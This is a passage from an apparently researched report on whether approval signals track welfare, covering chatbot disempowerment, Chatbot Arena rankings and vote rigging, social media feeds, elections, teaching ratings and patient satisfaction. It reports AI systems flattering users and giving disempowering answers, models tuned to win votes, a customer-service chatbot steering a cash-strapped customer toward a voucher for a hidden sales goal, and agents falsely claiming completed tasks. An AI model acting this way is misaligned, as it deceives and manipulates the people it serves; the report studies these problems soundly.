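The severity ratings are also approximate. The researchers report that over 95 per cent of Claude's labels were within one level of a human's. With only four levels, this is a lenient test, since someone who labelled every conversation "mild" would pass it on all but the severe ones. The study also covers single conversations with one company's chatbot, and mostly measures the potential for harm. The study probably misses many people who came to regret following Claude's advice, because few would have gone back to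 the chatbot to say so.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause. The timing roughly matches the release of new Claude models, but the rise was gradual. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, users may have had fewer ordinary failures to report, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the ratings.

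### What a preference model rewarded

Developers don't usually train a chatbot on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's preference models. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that each ended with a user request that could invite a disempowering answer, such as asking Claude to confirm a doubtful claim. A smaller Claude model, instructed to encourage disempowerment, wrote ten answers to each, and the researchers kept the 360 conversations that most often led to disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each of the 360, and Opus 4.5 judged whether each answer supported disempowerment. For example, if a user asked Claude to make a moral judgment for them, Opus 4.5 counted a direct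 verdict as disempowering, but not an answer that helped the user work out their own view.

The researchers applied best-of-N sampling to these answers, using the preference model to choose. For comparison, they used two artificial scorers, one that avoided disempowering answers whenever possible and one that sought them out. For example, if half of the answers to a prompt are disempowering and there are eight to choose from, the avoiding scorer picks a disempowering answer only when all eight are, which happens once in 256 times, while the seeking scorer picks one 255 times out of 256.

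With the real preference model, the share of disempowering answers stayed close to its level without selection as $N$ increased. The model neither reproduced the attraction to such answers that the thumbs data suggest nor corrected for it. A developer who wants fewer disempowering answers would have to reward avoiding them directly.

An unchanged average could still hide differences between prompts, since Shapira and colleagues found that selection made answers more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others. The judge was also noisy, sometimes giving different verdicts on answers that had no apparent difference, or that gave the same advice with and without a phrase such as "but you know best". Finally, the 360 prompts were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the test is weak evidence of how the preference model affects ordinary conversations.

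### How a public leaderboard turns votes into scores

Developers also compete for approval in public. On the website Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, anyone can enter a prompt and receive answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. Arena publishes a ranking of models based on these votes, and a high position is valuable publicity.

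Arena can't rank models just by how often they win, since some face stronger opponents than others. It fits one Bradley-Terry score per model to all the votes, in the same way that a developer fits a preference model. Its scores use the scale familiar from chess ratings, on which a model with score $R_A$ should beat one with score $R_B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

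A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64 per cent, and a lead of 10 points means 51.4 per cent. Models several places apart can therefore be nearly level. Arena now shows, next to each model's rank, the range of ranks consistent with the statistical uncertainty.

As a measure of average welfare, the scores have the same limits as other Bradley-Terry scores, and they also depend on who visits the site and what they ask. The method's major advantage is that visitors ask their own questions and don't know which company made which answer, so neither memorised test questions nor a brand's reputation should decide the vote.

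### Longer answers, emojis and Llama 4

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group then running Chatbot Arena, asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than many people's experience suggested. In *Does style matter?* (2024), the group reported that the ranking depended heavily on presentation. It changed when they corrected for answer length and for formatting such as headings and lists, with length having by far the largest effect.

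The correction, called style control, adds the difference in style between two answers to the formula for predicting votes. Writing $r$ for a model's corrected score, $s$ for the style of its answer and $\sigma$ for the Bradley-Terry curve,

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)\big).$$

The fit estimates the scores and the style effect $\gamma$ together from all the votes. Suppose model A writes longer answers than model B and beats it in 60 per cent of votes, and that the extra length alone would win 57 per cent of votes between two otherwise equal models. After the correction, A's expected win rate against B is 53 per cent.

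This removes a known bias, but it can also remove credit for better answers. If long answers tend to be more thorough, the formula attributes some of the effect of thoroughness to length. The correction also covers only the features that someone has thought to measure. Chen, Chiang and colleagues noted in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that newer models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive, and they extended the correction to emojis and sentiment. They acknowledged that a positive tone and a good answer may go together for other reasons. These corrections don't address answers that win votes by agreeing with the user.

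Developers can learn voters' tastes too. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that language models can rise in rankings such as Arena's by exploiting a liking for lists, links, bold text and emojis. It also reports that biasing less than 1 per cent of the training data was enough to make a preference model significantly biased.

The best-known example came in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high position on the site. The version in second place was an "experimental" one that Meta had not released, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The site's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. When the operators tested the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd.

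The operators said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name. Meta denied training on test questions. In January 2026, however, its departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

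Tuning a model for votes can evidently move it a long way up the ranking. Style control lowered the experimental version only from second place to fifth, so length and formatting probably explain only a small part of its lead over the released version. The rest may have come from its chatty tone, better answers, or both. Nobody measured whether people who used the experimental version were better informed or better served.

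### Testing many versions and publishing one

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million contests on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models. It found that some companies tested many versions privately and published the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4.

This is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models instead of single answers. It raises the published score in two ways. One is luck, because each score is estimated from a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With margins of that size, a company that entered 27 copies of one model and kept the highest score would gain about 20 points on average without improving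 the model. Those points would raise its expected win rate against an equally good model from 50 to 53 per cent.

In its response to the paper, Arena estimated that luck of this kind adds only about 11 points when choosing the best of 50 private versions with 3,000 votes each, and that the gain shrinks to nothing as the published model collects new votes. It also pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical models overlapped, as one would expect. A simulation by Singh and colleagues had suggested much larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena reasonably objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose themselves.

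The other way to gain is to pick a version that voters actually prefer, and new votes won't reverse that gain. Two different versions of a larger model that Singh and colleagues entered scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between, although some of that gap may also be chance. Arena sees no harm in this, arguing that a lasting gain requires a substantially better model and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. Willison thinks this misses the main problem, which is that companies have an incentive to enter dozens of models and show the public only the winner.

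Arena's defence is sound if the version voters like most is also the one that serves people best. The GPT-4o update is a reason to doubt this, because OpenAI chose that update, HH, from several candidates in much the same way, by letting users pick. Votes are likely to be a better guide where visitors can check an answer, for example by running code.

When Arena tests a model, the model's developer can see the prompts that visitors enter. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data on the site, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received less than a third. They also trained a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but helped little with other tasks.

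The experiment shows that a model can improve on prompts typical of the site without improving much elsewhere, which looks like learning to win votes without becoming more capable in general. But Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, so no human voted on the answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many places the model would have gained in the real ranking.

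Both sides have interests in the dispute. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclosed this. Arena was defending its own product.

### Votes cast to change the ranking

All of this assumes that visitors vote honestly. The answers are anonymous, so someone who wants to promote a model has to recognise it first, but a program can learn to identify models from their writing. The simple strategy is then to vote for that model whenever it appears. This is slow, since each model appears in only about 1 per cent of contests, and moving up a single place can take more than 10,000 attempts.

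*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much faster method, which exploits how Arena calculates scores. If the favoured model has often beaten model B, a dishonest vote for B against a third model raises B's score and makes those earlier wins count for more. Votes in contests without the favoured model can therefore help it, and a program can work out which vote helps most each time. In simulations, adding a few hundred dishonest votes to about 1.7 million real ones was enough to improve a model's rank. In one example, a small Microsoft model rose 15 places.

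The researchers ran these attacks on a copy of the voting data, so the results don't show that anyone has rigged the real ranking. They told the site's operators about the problem in September 2024. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes a similar weakness, which had been reported a month earlier, and defences developed with the operators. Rigging differs from the ranking's other problems because it makes the votes a false record of what people like. Even a perfect defence would only restore an accurate record of visitors' preferences.

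### Arena in late 2026

Arena has since changed how it filters and weights votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In July 2025 it strengthened its filters for repeated prompts, which discard about 10 per cent of votes, and its filters for conversations in which the visitor tries to make a model reveal its identity. It also began to give more weight to less common kinds of contest. In September it began excluding people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

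In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had switched partway through into a contest between two models. This introduced new biases, as the votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one the voter had been chatting with. Arena now corrects for both biases using the same technique as for style.

Companies may still test several versions in private. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena shares the results only with the company and lists only publicly available models. A score earned before release is preliminary until enough new votes come in. To have a model listed before its public release, a company must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. These rules guard against lucky scores and a repeat of the Llama 4 episode, but they still allow a company to try many versions and release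 the one voters like best.

The ranking has also become a larger business. Sacra's analyst report *Arena owns model feedback loop* gives a total of 82 million votes by June 2026 and describes how Arena uses them to sell evaluation services. Arena therefore has commercial reasons to keep its ranking credible, but also to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that rankings based on public votes measure how persuasive typical users find answers to typical questions, not how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences. "Persuasive" is too sweeping, since people often vote for an answer because it is correct or its code works. The point about long tasks is stronger, because someone who votes after reading two answers can't yet know whether a business plan will succeed, and someone who has an AI agent work for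 an hour sees only part of what it did.

Arena has moved in this direction. In June 2026 it opened a separate ranking for agents that draws on what happens during a task, such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to ask again. These measures are also proxies, and some of the early ones rewarded the wrong thing. One score measured how reliably a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score well, and one that made none earned nothing. In September Arena changed the calculation to reward models that need fewer corrections. In October it added an Alignment Index, which covers failures that users can easily miss, such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have completed a task.

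## Evidence from feeds, elections, teaching and medicine

Social media feeds, elections, course evaluations and patient surveys have used approval to guide decisions for long enough that researchers can check how people fared. Approval has been a poor guide to welfare mainly when the harm came later, when people couldn't judge the quality of what they were approving, or when much of the harm fell on others.

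### What an engagement feed selects

In 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. Users could also choose a chronological feed, which showed the latest tweets from accounts they followed. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the top ten tweets from each feed for 806 American users. They asked each user about every tweet, in random order, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one.

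| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

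Users slightly preferred the engagement feed's selection overall, so engagement was of some use as a signal. But the political tweets the feed selected were angrier, and users wanted them less. Twitter's own tests had found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the site, so the company's usual measure would not have revealed this problem.

Milli and colleagues also examined a hypothetical feed based on stated preferences, made up of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had judged. This feed was less angry and less partisan, and contained less political hostility. But nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The feed also had fewer tweets from political opponents, so part of what made it more pleasant was that users saw less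 disagreement.

The small pool of tweets may partly explain this drawback. The engagement algorithm had chosen about half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, the feed contained much less hostility towards opponents but no more tweets from the reader's own side.

Engagement misleads, possibly because some of it is disapproval. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition, caring and personal freedom, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. From among those posts, the algorithm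 promoted values that had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own.

People's likes and reposts fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. People often reply to argue. Code that the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a system built this way could show users more of what they object to. Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

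Researchers tested engagement ranking on Bluesky, a smaller social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), they randomly gave 2,000 users an engagement feed, a chronological feed, or one that made toxic posts and people who post constantly less prominent, for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed showed about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80 per cent more after it. People who used the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile to political opponents, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky less than people with the less toxic feed did. However, Bluesky's users lean left and may not be typical.

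### Longer experiments with feeds

A feed that people use for months could also change what they want to see. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one used X more, and their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

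The likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and they kept following them after they turned the algorithm off. A chronological feed shows whatever a person has chosen to follow, so it doesn't reliably show what they would have wanted without the algorithm. This is a mild case of a system influencing the preferences it serves. A change in political opinion isn't a harm in itself, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the algorithm worked by making people's tastes easier to please. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being or on how much people disliked the other party. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it over the default, so the algorithm might affect other people differently.

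The longest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), ran for six months with 9,386 participants. A browser extension reordered, replaced or added posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for five groups and left a control group's feeds unchanged. The five new rankings included one that favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties and one that added reliable news. Together they reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes.

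These results weaken the simplest argument against engagement-based feeds, which is that a better feed would noticeably improve people's lives. They also show that a platform can reduce hostility without losing much use. But the extension only worked on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. It also couldn't change what other people posted, and people might post less outrage if a whole platform stopped rewarding it.

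### Giving up Facebook

A more direct test of whether a service benefits its users is to pay some of them to stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who did spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Their subjective well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, and after the experiment they used Facebook much less and valued it less.

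That last result matters for approval signals. Economists usually measure the benefit of a free service by asking how much people would need to be paid to give it up. If people ask for less after living without it, their earlier answers may have overstated the benefit, because someone who has used Facebook every day for years has little recent experience of the alternative. A month away may also break a habit or let some contacts lapse, which would make Facebook worth less to them afterwards without showing that their first answer was wrong.

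A much larger trial found a smaller effect. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. They paid some to deactivate for six weeks and the rest for one. Those who gave up Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than those who gave it up for one. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

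The Facebook effect is about a fifth of the average effect of psychological interventions to improve mood. The trial also mostly compared Facebook with other apps, because people used their phones for most of the time they saved.

Neither trial shows that Facebook makes its users worse off overall. A hedonist would give most weight to the improvement in mood. On an objective-list view, less knowledge of the news is a loss and more time with friends is a gain. But the measures of mood showed no sign of the large benefit that heavy daily use had suggested.

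### How much use people would rather avoid

People might use social media more than they want to because they find it hard to stop. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) estimates how much this happens, using an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who let an app record their phone use. The experiment tested separately for habit, where using an app now makes a person use it more later, and poor self-control, where a person plans to use it less and then doesn't.

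To measure habit, researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

To measure self-control, the researchers let some participants set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. The limits were optional, and someone with perfect self-control would have no use for them. Yet 89 per cent of those offered the tool used it, and average app use among everyone offered it fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

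The researchers put these results into an economic model of how people choose, which implied that participants would use social media 31 per cent less if they had no self-control problems. That is an average of 48 minutes a day, about twice the reduction that the limits achieved, so the estimate depends on the model as well as the experiment. Poor self-control added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. These heavy overusers account for a disproportionate share of the hours that a platform counts as approval.

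The two-self model of Kleinberg and colleagues describes this gap between plans and behaviour, but the loss seems far from the extreme in which the user gets nothing. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a summary also called *Digital addiction*, put the cost of overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20 billion a year across the United States. Estimates of the benefit of a single platform to American consumers range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. The time limits produced no statistically significant improvement in well-being, and paying people to cut down improved it by only 0.09 standard deviations, mostly by helping them to concentrate.

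The estimate could be too high or too low for today's feeds. Researchers guided participants through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective than they would be in an ordinary app. But the experiment took place in 2020, before short videos became so common.

### Services that people use and wish did not exist

The large estimates of consumer benefit assume that a person who gives up a platform is no worse off than if it had never existed. That is reasonable for most products, since a person who stops buying oranges is not harmed when other people keep buying them. But someone who leaves Instagram while all their friends stay may miss invitations, jokes and news about the people they know.

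Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this assumption with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much a student would have to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked the same question for a case where other participants at the student's university would also be asked to deactivate, and finally for one where all participants there would deactivate together. The students knew their answers could lead to real offers of money. The table gives the average values among users. A negative figure means they would pay for the platform to go.

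| Situation over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping access while others use it as now | $55 | $47 |
| Keeping access while some others leave | $39 | $37 |
| The platform staying active for everyone taking part | −$24 | −$6 |

The first and last rows together show how the trap works. If everyone on campus uses TikTok, a student with the average values for TikTok is $24 worse off than if nobody did. If everyone else uses it and the student does not, the student is $79 worse off, which is $55 worse than using it. So students in this position use TikTok, though each would pay to have it gone from the campus. A company that measured use, or even willingness to pay for access, would conclude that it was doing these students a great deal of good.

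People who didn't use the platforms wanted them gone even more than users did. Including them raised the average amount students would pay for a joint deactivation to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. A platform's data doesn't capture this preference among non-users. Among users who wished Instagram did not exist, 76 per cent gave fear of missing out as their main reason for using it, compared with 40 per cent for TikTok. As a check, the researchers asked the same questions about a maps app, and only 5 per cent of students said they would prefer a world without it.

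In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that 60 per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on its presence when money was involved, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram the figures were 46 and 57 per cent. The money question concerned a month's break shared with all one's friends, which may appeal to someone who would not want TikTok gone for good. The participants were all students, who may fear missing out more than older people do. Some of the researchers have founded a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

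If the finding holds more widely, trials that pay individuals to leave a platform will understate what people would gain by leaving together. Someone who deactivates Facebook alone gains free time but misses what their friends are doing on it.

### When leaders choose the popular policy

Voters can also approve of policies that serve them badly, and a leader who wants to be re-elected may knowingly adopt those policies. Political scientists call this pandering. In *Leadership and Pandering* (2001), Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts showed that it can happen even when voters are rational and the leader cares about the public.

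A simplified version of their model has two policies. On what the public knows, policy A has a 60 per cent chance of being the better one and policy B has a 40 per cent chance. Half of all leaders are competent and always know which is better. The others have evidence that points the right way 70 per cent of the time. If such a leader's evidence favours B, the probability that B really is better is

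$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.3} = 0.61,$$

so the leader ought to choose B, despite its unpopularity.

Voters can't see the evidence, but they can learn something about the leader from the choice. If every leader followed the evidence, competent ones would choose A 60 per cent of the time and the others 54 per cent. Voters would therefore give a leader who chose A a 53 per cent chance of being competent, and one who chose B a 47 per cent chance. If the challenger has a 50 per cent chance of being competent, it makes sense to keep a leader who chose A and dismiss one who chose B. A leader whose evidence favours B therefore has a reason to choose A.

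Pandering in this model requires a fairly close election. If the challenger had only a 40 per cent chance of being competent, the leader would win with either policy, and at 60 per cent would lose with either, so pandering would gain nothing. It also requires that voters might not learn the policy's result before they vote. If they were sure to learn it, they would re-elect only leaders who had chosen correctly, and following the evidence would be the best way to win. In the example, if voters assume that leaders follow their evidence, a leader who cares only about winning will pander unless voters have more than about an 82 per cent chance of learning the result before they vote.

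Pandering is limited because voters who expect it are less impressed by popular choices. If less competent leaders always chose A, choosing A would become a sign of incompetence. But in this example, when voters never learn the result in time, less competent leaders still pander on about 13 per cent of the occasions when their evidence favours B.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole (2004) used a similar model in *The Politician and the Judge* to ask which decisions should be left to officials who need votes. Elections let the public remove officials whose aims differ from its own, and give such officials a reason to behave. They also tempt officials who share the public's aims to do what is popular when they know it is wrong. Maskin and Tirole conclude that officials who don't face re-election are likely to do better when the public knows little about the question and takes a long time to learn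 whether a decision was right, as with many technical matters. Such officials may also protect minorities from a majority that gains a little by harming them a great deal. However, an unelected official who turns out to have bad aims is hard to remove.

### Disaster relief and disaster preparedness

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US counties' votes in presidential elections with federal spending on natural disasters in those counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for money spent on relief after a disaster, but not for money spent on preparing for one. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. A government that wants votes therefore has a reason to spend too little on preparedness and be generous with relief.

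The study is observational, and the $15 is an estimated average that may not hold for each additional dollar. The voters also may not have been short-sighted. Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg (2018) argue in *Learning About Voter Rationality* that events outside a politician's control can rationally change votes, because voters can learn about the politician from them. After a flood, voters can see whether a government is able to organise help quickly. They learn much less from spending on flood defences in a dry year, since they can't easily tell a wise precaution from a contract awarded to favour the government's friends.

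This is a good defence of the voters, but a weaker one of votes as a measure of welfare. A politician has the same incentive to neglect flood protection whether voters ignore it because they are short-sighted or because they can't judge it. But the remedy depends on the reason. If voters can't judge the spending, an independent body that published credible estimates of the damage prevented might help.

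Elections also do considerable good. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used audits of Brazilian municipalities to compare mayors who could stand for re-election with mayors whom term limits barred from doing so. Those who could stand again misappropriated 27 per cent less public money. The need for approval seems to have restrained them even though voters rarely saw the accounts, presumably because exposure would have lost them votes at the next election.

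*Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara, 2015) found that electronic voting improved infant health in Brazil. The old paper ballots were difficult to fill in, and many votes from less educated people did not count. Electronic machines introduced in the 1990s fixed this. As states adopted the machines, their governments shifted spending towards health care, less educated mothers made more visits to doctors during pregnancy, and fewer of their babies had a low birth weight. Politicians were still seeking votes, but more votes from people who depended on public health care now counted, so ignoring those people's interests lost politicians more votes.

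### Students' ratings and later learning

A university can measure what students think of a teacher at the end of term, but the benefit of a good introductory course may only appear later. Scott Carrell and James West studied this in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), using data from the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors for required courses. All students in a course sit the same exams, and most go on to the same higher-level courses. A professor therefore can't appear effective just by attracting better students or setting an easier exam.

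Professors whose students did well in the introductory course tended to get better ratings, but their students did worse in later, more advanced courses than those of other professors. The clearest evidence came from calculus. More experienced and better qualified professors tended to produce lower marks in the first course and higher ones later. Carrell and West suggest that the less experienced professors may have taught more closely to the exam, while the others gave students a deeper understanding. The differences were modest, and Carrell and West could not observe the teaching.

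*Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors* (Michela Braga, Marco Paccagnella and Michele Pellizzari, 2014) found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan. Teachers whose students did better in later courses received worse ratings. The ratings also varied with the weather on the day students filled in the forms, which suggests that students were partly reporting how they felt.

Effort may explain part of this. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and colleagues randomly assigned physics students at Harvard to a polished lecture or to a class in which they worked through the same material themselves. Students who worked through the material scored higher on a test but felt that they had learned less. They seem to have taken the difficulty of the work as a sign that they were learning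 badly. A university that promoted teachers on student ratings alone would discourage them from using the better method.

Students' opinions can still be informative if one asks the right questions. The Measures of Effective Teaching project, funded by the Gates Foundation, surveyed pupils in American schools and reported in 2010 that their answers helped to predict how much a teacher's classes would learn. The most useful questions included whether the class stayed busy and whether pupils learned to correct their mistakes. These questions are about what pupils observe in the classroom rather than whether they like the teacher. But the project used tests to measure short-term learning, so it doesn't rule out the delayed effect that Carrell and West found.

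### Patients' ratings, treatment and survival

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Joshua Fenton and colleagues, 2012) reported an association between higher patient satisfaction and higher mortality. It used a national survey in which nearly 52,000 American adults rated their health care and how well their doctors listened and explained things, along with records of later deaths for about 36,000 of them. The most satisfied quarter of patients spent 9 per cent more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and had 12 per cent higher odds of a hospital admission in the following year. They were also 26 per cent more likely to die at any given time during the follow-up, which averaged about four years.

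One explanation is that doctors please patients by giving them treatment they don't need, which exposes them to side effects and complications. Illness could also produce the association, because seriously ill people see their doctors more often, may get more attention from them, and are more likely to die. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for chronic diseases and for how patients rated their own health, and the association was stronger when they left out the sickest patients. Even so, a survey can't record everything a doctor knows about a patient's condition. It seems unlikely that pleasing patients raises their risk of death by a quarter within a few years, so unmeasured illness probably explains some of the difference.

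Other research points the opposite way. In *Patient Satisfaction and Its Relationship With Clinical Quality and Inpatient Mortality in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (2010), Seth Glickman and colleagues found that among American hospitals treating heart attacks, those with more satisfied patients followed treatment guidelines more closely and had fewer deaths. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety and effectiveness* (2013), by Cathal Doyle, Laura Lennox and Derek Bell, covered 55 studies and found that better patient experience mostly went with safer and more effective care. These associations have confounders too. A well-run, well-staffed hospital may be both kinder and more competent without either quality causing the other.

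The two sets of findings may be compatible, because patients can be satisfied for different reasons. Some are satisfied because nurses came quickly and someone explained how to take the tablets, which matters for recovery, while others are satisfied because the doctor agreed to a scan they didn't need. Anthony Jerant, Fenton and colleagues (2018), in *Association of Clinician Denial of Patient Requests With Patient Satisfaction*, found that patients gave lower ratings to doctors who refused them a referral, a painkiller or another new drug. They found no clear effect for antibiotics, which patients asked for less often.

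In a larger comparison of nearly 8,000 general practices, *Antibiotic prescribing and patient satisfaction in primary care in England*, Mark Ashworth and colleagues (2016) did find that practices which prescribed fewer antibiotics had slightly less satisfied patients. A practice that prescribed 25 per cent less would be expected to fall three to six places out of a hundred in the national satisfaction ranking. The study compared practices at one point in time, and they may have differed in other ways. But doctors who worry about their ratings have some reason to prescribe an antibiotic for a cold, which it can't cure. The patient may well go home satisfied, but the prescription adds to bacterial resistance, which mostly harms people who didn't rate the visit.

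## How to audit a system for manipulation of participants

A health service can check patients' ratings against medical records to see whether doctors are prescribing antibiotics to win approval. Chatbots and feeds seldom leave such an independent record, so an auditor who suspects manipulation has to produce the evidence. The audit has five steps: name the participants and the approval signal, trace whether the system could raise the signal by changing the participants, choose a baseline for their uninfluenced judgment, run the tests, and follow up.

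### Tracing a path to the signal

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. Their participants are the users, and the signals might be minutes of use, messages sent and subscriptions renewed. The auditor has to find out how the company uses each signal. For example, it may train the chatbot on minutes of use, compare versions by that measure, or only report it to investors. OpenAI used approval both to train the sycophantic GPT-4o update and to choose it from several candidates, so an auditor who looked only at the training would have missed part of the pressure towards flattery.

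The auditor then looks for a path from the system's behaviour, through what a user believes, feels or wants, to the signal. A chatbot that sounds hurt when its user says goodbye may get another ten messages, which creates a path if the company counts messages. Making the user dependent raises the signal only if the company also counts later visits. The auditor has reason to test the system only if they find a path.

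Manipulation can also come from the operator's instructions rather than from training. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied businesses that give a customer-service chatbot a hidden sales goal. In one scenario, an airline customer says that money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When told to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. An auditor therefore needs the operator's instructions as well as the training data.

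### Why the baseline is disputed

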